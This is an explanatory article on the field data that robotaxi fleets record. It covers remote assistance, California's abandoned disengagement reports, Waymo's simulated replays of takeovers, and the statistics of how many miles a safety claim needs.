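# Field Data from Robotaxi Fleets: Incident Reports, Remote Assistance and Safety Evidence

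## What a robotaxi fleet records and what a safety claim needs

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for a fare with no human driver inside. Companies such as Waymo, a sister company of Google, run fleets of them in American cities. The cars' sensors record the street, and software flags hard stops. Remote staff log the help they give a car, such as getting it past roadworks, and someone writes a report after a crash. Regulators receive part of this material, and the public receives a smaller part. Companies use it to argue that their cars are safe, and critics use it to argue that they are not. Both arguments rely on counts of events, so both are limited by how those events are defined.

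### The driving system and its limits

Most of the terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document from an engineering society that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). California's rules for driverless cars cite it. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can do all of the driving, and keep doing it, within set conditions. The term applies to Levels 3, 4 and 5. The ADS performs the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is on it. That task excludes decisions about where to go and when to set off, so neither a passenger who types in an address nor a dispatcher who sends a car across town is driving.

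Robotaxis work at Level 4, which means that they drive themselves only inside an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. An ODD might be a few square miles of city streets in dry weather or a whole metropolitan area with its freeways. If a computing module breaks down or the car reaches the edge of its ODD, the ADS must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. Nobody in the car has to be ready to take the wheel, as somebody would at Level 3.

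The term "minimal risk condition" sounds more reassuring than its definition. Pulling over to the shoulder or driving back to the depot qualifies, but SAE International also allows a stop in the car's current path of travel. A robotaxi standing still in a live lane at rush hour can therefore be in a minimal risk condition.

### Safety driver, remote assistant, remote driver

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat while the ADS drives. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), December draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, uses the term "test driver" for a person who watches the road, the vehicle and the ADS and can take over immediately. Miles with a safety driver are a different kind of evidence from miles without one, because the driver may have prevented a crash that the ADS was about to cause.

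A remote assistant gives the ADS information, advice or a revised goal when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, but the ADS still does all the driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that writes best practices for automated vehicles, calls the conditions that lead a car to request such help "triggers".

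A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time from a distance and can overrule the ADS. SAE International does not count this as driving automation because a human is driving.

The line between remote assistance and remote driving depends on the definition used. Under California's draft, a worker who watches a car's video feed and can order the car to stop could be a remote assistant, since the definition allows a command to go to a minimal risk condition. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts monitoring the road from beyond line of sight, with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention, as remote driving. European Union law, as the French transport directorate DGITM (2024) summarises it, provides for a "remote intervention operator" who may not drive the vehicle. A company's statement that it has no remote drivers therefore depends on whose definition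 it is using. In *Advice, not control* (2026), its own account of its operation, Waymo writes that its service does not rely on remote drivers, that its assistants answer specific requests and do not watch cars continuously, and that the ADS may reject their advice.

### An invented trip and the records it leaves

The following trip is invented. At 17:42:00 a driverless taxi in San Francisco, with one passenger, stops behind a delivery van that blocks its lane, and the ADS sends a request for help. Twenty seconds later a remote assistant who has looked at the camera images proposes a path around the van. The ADS accepts it, waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pulls out. At 17:42:58 a pedestrian steps out from in front of the van. The taxi brakes hard and stops short of her. At 17:43:00 the car behind hits the taxi's rear bumper.

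Two regulators may learn about this minute: the California DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Companies' systems differ, but the records would look roughly like this.

| Moment | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Sensor log: data from cameras and other sensors, with the ADS's reading of the scene | The company |
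| Request and advice | Log of the assistance session: the request, what the assistant saw and sent, what the ADS did with it | The company |
| Hard braking | Event trigger: a mark in the log when braking passes a set strength, so that engineers can find the moment again | The company, and the California DMV if the braking meets the state's definition |
| Impact | Recording of the seconds before the collision, and a crash report | The company has the recording; NHTSA receives the report if the crash meets its thresholds |

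The company may not have to keep all of these records. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a data recorder that captures the status and operation of the car's sensors for 30 seconds before a collision. In the invented trip, those 30 seconds begin at 17:42:30, ten seconds after the assistant sent the path. An investigator who had only the recorder's output would see the taxi pull out around a van but would not learn that a person had suggested it. The assistance log would show this, but the recorder's definition doesn't cover that log or the sensor data from earlier in the day. The company decides whether to keep them unless another rule or an investigator's demand requires it to.

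Whether and when a company must report a crash depends on details that have little to do with how well the taxi drove. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes in which the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until its end. Suppose another vehicle hits a taxi that strikes nothing itself, and the ADS behaves the same way in each of the following cases. If nobody is hurt and the expected damage is $600, the company need not report the crash, because the damage does not exceed the $1,000 threshold. If the damage is $1,400, the company must report the crash by the fifteenth of the following month. If an ambulance takes the passenger to hospital or either car is towed away, the company must report within five days of learning of the crash.

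California also has a category for cars that get stuck, called vehicle immobilization. The state's draft of December 2025 defines it as a stop in an active travel lane from which a driverless car cannot continue, so that somebody must retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The taxi behind the van does not qualify, because advice was enough to get it moving. It would have qualified if the assistant had found no way around and a worker had come to drive it off. The California Public Utilities Commission, like the DMV, has a claim on such data. The law firm Covington notes in *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the DMV rules finalised on April 28, 2026 do not change the Commission's separate robotaxi requirements.

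### Exposure

A count of crashes or other events mostly measures how big a company is unless it is divided by exposure, the amount of driving (in miles, hours or trips) in which the event could have happened. Suppose that in one week, one fleet has ten crashes over 4 million miles and another has two over 100,000 miles. Their rates are 2.5 and 20 crashes per million miles, so the fleet with fewer crashes has eight times the crash rate.

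Real fleets reach the larger of those sizes. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, but the ratio doesn't show that the cars seldom need help. Some of the cars are presumably parked or charging at any moment, and 70 people could be answering a few requests an hour or a great many. Calculating requests per mile would require the number of requests, which Waymo's figures don't include.

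The unit of exposure also has to suit the question. Miles work well for collisions in moving traffic. Trips are better for injuries at the kerb, where passengers open doors into cycle lanes, and blocked streets are better measured by the minutes each car stood in the way. Miles also differ in risk. A mile on a wide, dry suburban road offers fewer chances to hit a pedestrian than a mile downtown on a wet Saturday night, and each company chooses the operational design domain (ODD) in which it collects its miles. Total miles alone can therefore make a company that drives in easy places look safer than it is.

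In California, a company may charge the public for rides at the deployment stage. To apply for its first deployment permit, it must report its autonomous test miles in the ODD it applies for, which provide a denominator for incident rates, along with the past year's collision reports, hard-braking events and, for Level 4 cars, immobilizations. The minimum for ordinary cars is 50,000 test miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in about two hours at the weekly mileage it reported. Testing over that distance can reveal a fault that occurs every few hundred miles, but serious injuries are so rare that it provides almost no evidence of how often they occur.

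### Outcomes and warning signs

Crashes and injuries are outcomes, meaning harm that has already occurred. A small fleet may go months without any, which leaves engineers with little to learn from. Companies and regulators therefore also collect warning signs, which are far more frequent events that may precede harm, such as near misses, hard braking, software failures and requests for help. Unlike outcomes, each warning sign needs an argument connecting it to harm, and that argument can overstate or understate the risk.

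In the invented trip, the taxi's hard braking spared the pedestrian but also caused the following driver to run into the taxi. A count of hard-braking events would include it once without showing whether the taxi drove well or should have passed the van slowly enough to need no emergency stop. Requests for help are just as ambiguous. A car that requests advice in front of a blocked lane may be working as its engineers intended. If requests per mile fall from one year to the next, the software may have become better at handling blocked lanes, or it may have become more prone to proceed when it should wait, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two. A regulator who rewarded companies for low numbers would make the second possibility more likely.

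For years, California required companies to report disengagements, occasions when automated driving was switched off during tests. It has now replaced that requirement. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the new rule, companies report a test driver's takeover only when the cause is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the ADS from driving reliably. This removes a lot of noise, but it also makes the record depend more on the company's own judgement of why the driver took over. A takeover recorded as precautionary, and so left out of the reports, may have averted a crash.

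### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers write a safety case to argue that a car is safe enough, because even a complete list of events is not itself such an argument. The California DMV's draft describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

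Here is an example of a claim, invented like the trip: "When a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped vehicle, the taxi avoids striking her wherever a collision is physically avoidable." The argument could be that the ADS slows down whenever a parked vehicle blocks its view, that its sensors detect a person within a stated fraction of a second, and that the brakes can stop the car in the distance left. Evidence for these steps would come from track tests with dummies, simulation and the fleet's own records of hard braking. Spelling out the argument makes it clear what would count against it. For example, a single case in which the taxi passed a parked van at full speed would damage the argument, even if nobody stepped out. Companies can detect such cases by attaching a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, to a claim.

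The invented crash also bears on more than one claim. It supports the claim about pedestrians and counts slightly against another the company might make, that its cars brake in ways following drivers can anticipate, though one event seldom settles either.

The California DMV receives a comprehensive description of the safety case. It reasons that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, so it asks companies to describe how that evidence supports the case. Reviewing a description is manageable for a state agency, but a reviewer who relies on it sees the company's summary of its field data and may never see the logs. The department may consult outside experts in its review. The description must cover artificial intelligence safety as well as more traditional subjects such as cybersecurity and functional safety, which deals with components that break.

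### Why learned software needs data from the road

In conventional software, programmers write the rules, and other programmers can read them to work out what the program will do. Much of the software in an ADS instead consists of neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical values in a network until its outputs fit a large number of recorded examples. Anyone with access can inspect those values, but nobody can tell from reading them what the system will do when a pedestrian carries a mattress across the street. Engineers have to test the system in simulation, on a test track and finally in traffic, where situations arise that nobody thought to simulate.

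An ADS can also fail while its sensors and computers are working properly, for example by mistaking a cyclist for a signpost. SAE International defines a "system failure" as a malfunction that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving, and it is debatable whether a single error by working software fits that definition. The California DMV describes the subject of its artificial intelligence requirement as "risks unique to machine learning", but that phrase gives little indication of what the risks are.

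A new software release can also change behaviour that engineers did not intend to change. Retraining a network to handle delivery vans better may shift its behaviour near school buses, because both depend on the same parameters. Ten million safe miles with last month's software are therefore evidence about this month's only to the extent that the company can show the relevant behaviour has not changed. The California DMV accordingly treats the safety case as a document that a company must refine throughout the life of the ADS, and its draft testing rules require companies to identify the software version on each test vehicle.

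Outsiders may not get that information for crashes. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, but companies can request confidentiality for three items: the written account of what happened, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the version of the automation. If NHTSA keeps the version confidential, a researcher who sees crashes increase after a software update cannot tell which crashes happened under the old release and which under the new one.

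## Disengagement reports in California, 2014 to 2026

California has the longest public record of problems with self-driving software. From September 2014 to November 2025, companies testing automated cars on the state's roads had to count disengagements, which are times when the software or the test driver switched off automated driving. The California DMV published the companies' reports. Journalists used them to rank companies, and engineers searched them for the causes of failures. The state abolished the reporting requirement in April 2026.

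### The definition and the yearly report

The legislature legalised testing with a human driver in 2012, and the DMV's rules followed in 2014. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, gives the former definition of a disengagement. One occurred when the autonomous mode was deactivated because a failure of the technology was detected, or because the test driver had to take immediate manual control for safe operation. For cars without a driver, a disengagement was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

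Under that wording, a company does not have to report it when a driver takes over because her shift is ending. If she takes over because a cyclist ahead is wobbling, the company has to report it only if safety "required" the takeover, and each company decided that for itself.

Each yearly report listed the disengagements and the miles each test car had driven each month. In later reports, the entry for each disengagement gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The company described the cause in its own words, in anything from a phrase to several sentences, because the DMV supplied no list of causes. The reports for 2015 to 2017 also included reaction times, measured from an alert to the moment the driver took control.

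Companies had to report disengagements only for miles driven under a testing permit, so the reports don't cover trips with paying passengers under a deployment permit. In the last reporting year, all permit holders together logged about 9 million test miles, of which 4.2 million were driverless. The California State Assembly credits Waymo alone with 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of about 22 million a year.

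### What researchers found

The first large studies appeared in 2018. In *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) combined data from 2014 to 2017 that they called fragmented. They calculated how often disengagements occurred and how far cars drove before a failure, classified the triggers, and identified several shortcomings in the regulations.

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) studied which parts of the system caused disengagements. Companies had filed scanned documents in different layouts, so the team converted them to text, built a dictionary of phrases that indicated each cause, and assigned each event to the cause whose keywords it matched most. Their data covered 12 companies and 144 cars, which drove 1,116,605 miles and had 5,328 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2016. They traced 64%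 of the disengagements to machine learning (about 44% to perception and 20% to planning and control). Most of the rest were hardware faults and ordinary software problems such as crashes and freezes.

That 64% depends heavily on how the team classified the disengagements. The team counted undetected roadworks, cyclists and bad weather as perception faults. It also put a disengagement that Waymo attributed to "a recklessly behaving road user" under machine learning, because it thought the software should have coped. Someone else could reasonably have blamed the road user. Bosch and GM Cruise reported 2,351 of the disengagements between them and labelled them all planned tests, so the team had to judge that the failures during those tests were unplanned. Some entries were plainly wrong, such as a Volkswagen reaction time of nearly four hours, when the average was 0.85 seconds.

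Banerjee and colleagues also found that companies with more miles had fewer disengagements per mile, with a correlation of −0.87 on logarithmic scales. They took this as a sign that the software improves with testing. That may be right, but a company whose cars constantly need rescue will also find it hard to drive many miles. Test drivers reacted more slowly as the miles built up, which the team interpreted as a loss of alertness as the software gets better. The correlation was weak (0.19 for Waymo), but it is relevant to any claim that a safety driver will always catch the software's errors.

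Later data sets were larger but not much better. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, describe an earlier analysis of 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. The analysts discarded about 147,000 of them because they came from two companies that had described every driver's intervention as "operator takeover". Further exclusions left 5,731, under 4% of the total.

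Khan and colleagues studied the 14,778 disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023. Test drivers initiated 86% of them, often out of caution, because they were instructed to take over if they had any doubt. Apple, which never offered a robotaxi service, filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports. The reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions. Between the two years, the share that the team attributed to planning fell from 30% to 9%, while the share for prediction, the software's guess at what other road users will do, rose from 19% to 30%. But companies had joined and left the programme, and those that stayed may have changed their software, routes or wording, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether planning software improved.

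*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier work and reports that, up to 2019, software-initiated disengagements became rarer with experience, while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent. It attributes the frequent driver-initiated disengagements to a lack of trust in the technology, but company instructions would explain them equally well.

### Miles per disengagement as a ranking

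Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives one number that anyone can compare. When Google published its first report in January 2016, Fortune (2016) presented it as a clearer picture of the software's reliability than the company's accident record. According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, Google reported an improvement from 785 miles per disengagement at the end of 2014 to 5,318 a year later, counting only disengagements in which the driver had to take control immediately.

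IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* charted the next year's figures for nine companies. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, compared this with the parts maker Delphi's 178 in 3,125 miles, or one in less than 18 miles. It concluded that no company was ready to remove the driver. Piekniewski (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update*, plotted the yearly figures and called Waymo the unquestionable leader of the race.

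Papers on other subjects then used these figures. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a paper on queues, treated Waymo's 11,154 miles per disengagement and GM Cruise's 5,205 as the rates at which driverless cars would call for a remote operator. These are different events, because a test driver in the car judges when to take over, while the software sends a request for remote help.

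Companies objected to the ranking even when they came first. Waymo described disengagements in its 2016 report as a natural part of testing, and Google had already written that it did not aim to minimise them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the leading rate fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, and compares this with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for American cars in 2018. The trend cannot be used to predict when automated cars would match that crash rate, because a disengagement is not a crash. Researchers also objected that the reports contained too little about the roads and the events to support a safety requirement, and would not show a sensor failure that went undetected or that another part of the system covered.

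### The same software under two sets of instructions

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the ranking can be. Two companies, Early and Late, each test identical software for 100,000 miles. In each company's test, the software encounters 100 doubtful situations. It would handle 90 of them on its own, and the other 10 would each end in a collision if nobody intervened.

Suppose two companies, Early and Late, are testing robotaxis. Early tells its test drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt, and they do so 100 times without hitting anything. Late tells its drivers to wait until a collision is imminent. They take over 10 times, and on one of those occasions they act too late to prevent the collision.

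| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 100 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes during testing | 0 | 1 |
| Collisions the software would have had alone | 10 | 10 |

Late drives ten times as many miles per disengagement as the other company but has a worse crash record. Both companies use the same software, so neither ranking reflects a difference in software, and both rankings would reverse if the companies exchanged instructions.

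If Early improved its software until both kinds of situation were half as common, it would have 50 disengagements, or one every 2,000 miles. Late would still drive five times as far per disengagement, even though Early's software would be twice as good. To catch up through engineering, Early would have to eliminate nine tenths of the original doubtful situations. It could catch up much faster by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. A company that cared about its place in the table therefore had a reason to do this, although other people on the road would bear part of the risk.

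The measure is less bad for following one company over time, if the company's instructions, routes and reading of the law stay the same. Outsiders could not tell from the reports whether any of these had changed.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

An engineer reviewing a takeover wants to know what the car would have done without it, and simulation can suggest an answer. The engineer takes the recording up to the moment of the takeover, lets the software continue from there in a virtual copy of the scene, and checks whether a collision follows.

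Google did this for its first report. 9to5Google reports that 13 of the 69 driver takeovers would have ended in contact with an object, and that the car would have been at fault in 10 of those 13. Two of the objects were traffic cones. In Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016), Chris Urmson, head of engineering on Google's project, attributes the other three to another driver's recklessness.

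A perfect replay removes the distortion for the invented companies, giving each a total of 10 collisions. Early's 100 takeovers yield 10 simulated collisions, and Late's yield nine in addition to its real crash. A flawed simulator brings some of the distortion back. If it wrongly predicts a collision in one of every 30 harmless takeovers, Early's total rises to 13, while Late's stays at 10 because its drivers never made a harmless takeover.

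*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Waymo staff, is the most detailed public use of the method. Francesca Favarò, who had led the 2018 study of California's reports, co-wrote it. The paper covers 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator at the wheel in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020, all in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

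The replay had four steps:

1. The simulator started from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration at the takeover, fed the recorded sensor data to the software version that had been running that day, and calculated where the car would have gone.
2. It compared this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the positions never overlapped, there was no contact.
3. If they did overlap, a model of human behaviour replaced the other road user's recorded movement. The simulated person braked or swerved after a set response time.
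4. If contact still followed, analysts estimated the likely injury from the speed and angle of the impact and the object struck.

The third step is needed because the other people in the recording were reacting to the operator. For example, the software may begin to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that she isn't going to cross and resumes speed, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. If a replay let the software keep slowing but reused that driver's recorded movement, he would hit the car, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

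Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, and expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injury. Eight contacts, five of them simulated, were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. In all eight, another road user had broken a rule or made an error. In four of the simulated contacts, the car was slowing to turn right when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, but in the simulation, which left out the takeover, the car turned into the passing vehicle.

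Most of the contacts, and most of the worst ones, therefore occurred only in Waymo's simulator. One of the eight worst involved a driver coming the wrong way up the Waymo car's lane at night. In the replay, the Waymo car stops and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because the analysts assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed an attentive driver, the replay might not have ended in a collision. The simulator could also make the opposite error and show a safe outcome by assuming that a driver was looking at the road when he would have been looking at his phone. The behaviour models gave a single response to each situation rather than a range. They were proprietary, and outsiders could not rerun the simulations. The paper acknowledges that such results are informative but not definitive.

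Disengagement rates depend heavily on what counts as a disengagement. In the paper, 27 disengagements led to simulated contact and over 99.9% did not. If that percentage refers to the same 6.1 million miles, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. The California ranking that circulated in 2019 put Waymo at one every 11,154 miles. The two figures cover different roads and also use different definitions. The paper counted every time the system was switched off, while California's rule counted only disengagements related to failure or safety.

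According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened after its drivers' takeovers and excluded from its California counts the cases in which nothing bad would have followed. Its counts therefore depended on the simulator's results and were not directly comparable with the raw counts of a company that reported every takeover.

### Why California ended the reports, and what replaced them

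The change came from comments on the April 2025 draft rules. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, issued in December 2025, explains that commenters wanted companies to report system failures instead of disengagements. They argued that the old requirement could lead to burdensome over-reporting of routine events that had no bearing on safety. The department agreed, and added in its final statement that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

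The California DMV writes that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the legal definition covered only failures and cases in which safety required the driver to take over. The federal study found that the reports did contain many precautionary takeovers. Still, much of the confusion arose because each company was left to interpret the definition, which the department could have tightened.

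Companies must still report takeovers that follow a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system, including one that only degrades or inhibits the driving. The California State Assembly lists these takeovers among the reports due under both testing and deployment permits. A takeover requires a test driver, so it cannot occur in a driverless car, and the new reports on immobilization matter more for those cars.

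The new measure's coverage will depend on how companies interpret the word "malfunction". An analysis of the 2021 disengagement reports, summarised by Khan and colleagues, separated faults, such as a crashed program or a broken sensor, from insufficiencies, in which everything works as built but the software misses an object or misjudges another car's path. Insufficiencies made up 69% of the cases and faults 14%. If companies read the new rule as covering only faults, they will leave out most of the errors typical of learned software. If they read "degraded" broadly, they will include many of these errors, and the numbers will again differ by company for reasons unrelated to safety.

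Most researchers who criticized the old reports had asked for better ones. Khan and colleagues proposed a standard template that included their list of causes and fields for the traffic situation, the road and the weather. Banerjee and colleagues wanted the reports to include the miles between disengagements for each vehicle. In 2018 they called California's dataset the only public one on the failures of automated vehicles. That stopped being true in 2021, when federal crash reporting began, but crash reports leave out errors that a test driver corrected before a crash.

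Abolishing the disengagement reports also breaks the only long public series. Eleven reporting periods used roughly the same definition, and a count of system failures cannot extend them because it excludes the precautionary takeovers that made up much of the old totals. Companies must still report their total miles. Losing the ranking by miles per disengagement does little harm, but the free-text descriptions are harder to replace. Though repetitive, they included thousands of cases in which a trained person saw the software misread a street and took over before seeing what would happen.

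## How many miles a safety claim needs

Counting deaths avoids arguments over what a disengagement is, but deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before the count means much. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that distance in *Driving to safety*. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and they disclosed that Kalra's spouse was an engineer on Google's driverless car project. They used the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles). Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Average human drivers would cover that distance without a death about 99 times in 100, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence about how safe Google's cars were.

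### The zero-event bound

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. Its true death rate per mile, r, is unknown. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)^n, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). If that chance is below 5% for some value of r, a fleet with that rate would have needed a lot of luck to keep a clean record, and an analyst can reject the value. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives the mileage:

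e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

If the human fatality rate r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance n is 275 million miles. The 95% confidence level means that a fleet at least as dangerous as the average human driver would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the fleet is as safe as human drivers. Calculating that probability requires a prior assumption about how safe the fleet is.

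Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Robotaxi fleets are now larger, and at four million miles a week Waymo would cover that distance in about 16 months. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's total was over 220 million miles through March 2026. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that companies could not collect this much evidence before releasing the cars. That still holds, because Waymo reached its total by running driverless cars among the public.

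The bound also assumes no deaths. The same test requires 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. A stricter target raises the mileage too. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a target of 0.71 deaths per 100 million miles and a "safety factor" of 2, which gives 844 million miles. The safety factor doubles the mileage, which in a test without deaths is the same as requiring 99.75% confidence instead of 95%.

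### Showing an improvement

Few people would accept robotaxis just because they are probably no worse than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's rate to within 20%, and how many to show that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
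|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from this formula, in which r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the fleet's true rate:

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

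The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. Without the 0.842, the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that is 20% better would fail the test half the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or about a thousand years at Waymo's weekly mileage.

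These figures are the same in Kalra and Paddock's original *Driving to Safety*, which RAND published in April 2016, and in the journal edition. The formulas also produce them. The journal edition adds a warning that proof may take even more miles because developers will change the cars during the test.

The figure of billions of miles applies to small improvements over human drivers, though people often quote it for any robotaxi. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% lower than that of human drivers, it would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which is enough to pass the test. Waymo drives that far in under three years. Kalra and Paddock's formula doesn't suit this case because it relies on an approximation they recommend only above 30 events.

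The human rate is uncertain as well. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND testimony gives 1.12 for 2015. It also covers motorcycles, lorries, and driving on rural highways, where robotaxis seldom or never operate.

### Intervals for small counts

A rate calculated from only a few deaths can be far from the true rate. Analysts usually assume that the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is then the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many deaths as were observed, and the upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of that many or fewer.

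Applied to 220 million miles, with hypothetical numbers of deaths, the method gives these results:

| Deaths | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.01 to 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.11 to 3.28 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 0.74 to 5.30 |
| 7 | 3.18 | 1.28 to 6.56 |

The human rate of 1.09 lies inside every interval except the last. At this mileage, seven deaths would show that the fleet was more dangerous than human drivers, but even zero deaths would not show that it was safer.

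Dividing the record by city makes the problem worse because each city has fewer miles. Waymo (2026) reported in June that a typical driver covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A fleet only as safe as that driver would have a 30% chance of having none, so an Atlanta record with no such crashes would be weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

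The Poisson assumption is doubtful. A single crash can kill three people, so counting fatal crashes is more reliable than counting deaths. Cars with the same software share its faults, and a flood or a power cut can trigger the same fault in hundreds of them in one evening. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that software updates and changing environments can undermine the constant rate and the independence that these methods assume.

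### Updating a prior belief

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible event rates before the test, and revises it using the results. For event counts, the prior is usually a gamma distribution. Its two parameters, α and β, work like a number of events and a number of miles already observed. After k events in n miles, the analyst adds k to α and n to β. The mean of the revised distribution is the new α divided by the new β. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) uses this rule to score drivers trip by trip from car sensor data.

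A prior equivalent to one death in 100 million miles has an α of 1 and a β of 1 (in units of 100 million miles), so the average estimate is 1.0 death per 100 million miles. If the fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, α stays at 1 and β becomes 3. The estimate falls to 0.33, a weighted average in which the prior counts for one third and the new data for two thirds. The probability that the true rate is below 1.09 rises from 66% to 96%. If a death occurs in the next 100 million miles, α becomes 2 and β becomes 4. The estimate rises to 0.5 and the probability falls to 93%.

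Other analysts could start elsewhere and see the same 200 million miles:

| Prior belief, expressed as driving already seen | Probability that the fleet beats 1.09, before | After 200 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death in 20 million miles | 20% | 91% |
| 1 death in 100 million miles | 66% | 96% |
| 1 death in 1 billion miles | 99.998% | 99.9998% |

The optimist in the last row was already certain before the test began and learned almost nothing from it. Someone who sees only the final probability cannot tell how much of it came from the test miles. A company could choose such a prior in good faith, because the gamma distribution is convenient and someone has to choose its parameters.

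### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), at Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London, applied conservative Bayesian inference to automated cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In this method, the assessor states only what the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else.

Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for two statements. One is a degree of confidence, θ, that the car already meets an engineering goal, such as a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. The other is a lower limit on any car's death rate, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. They set this limit at one death in 10^15 miles. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.

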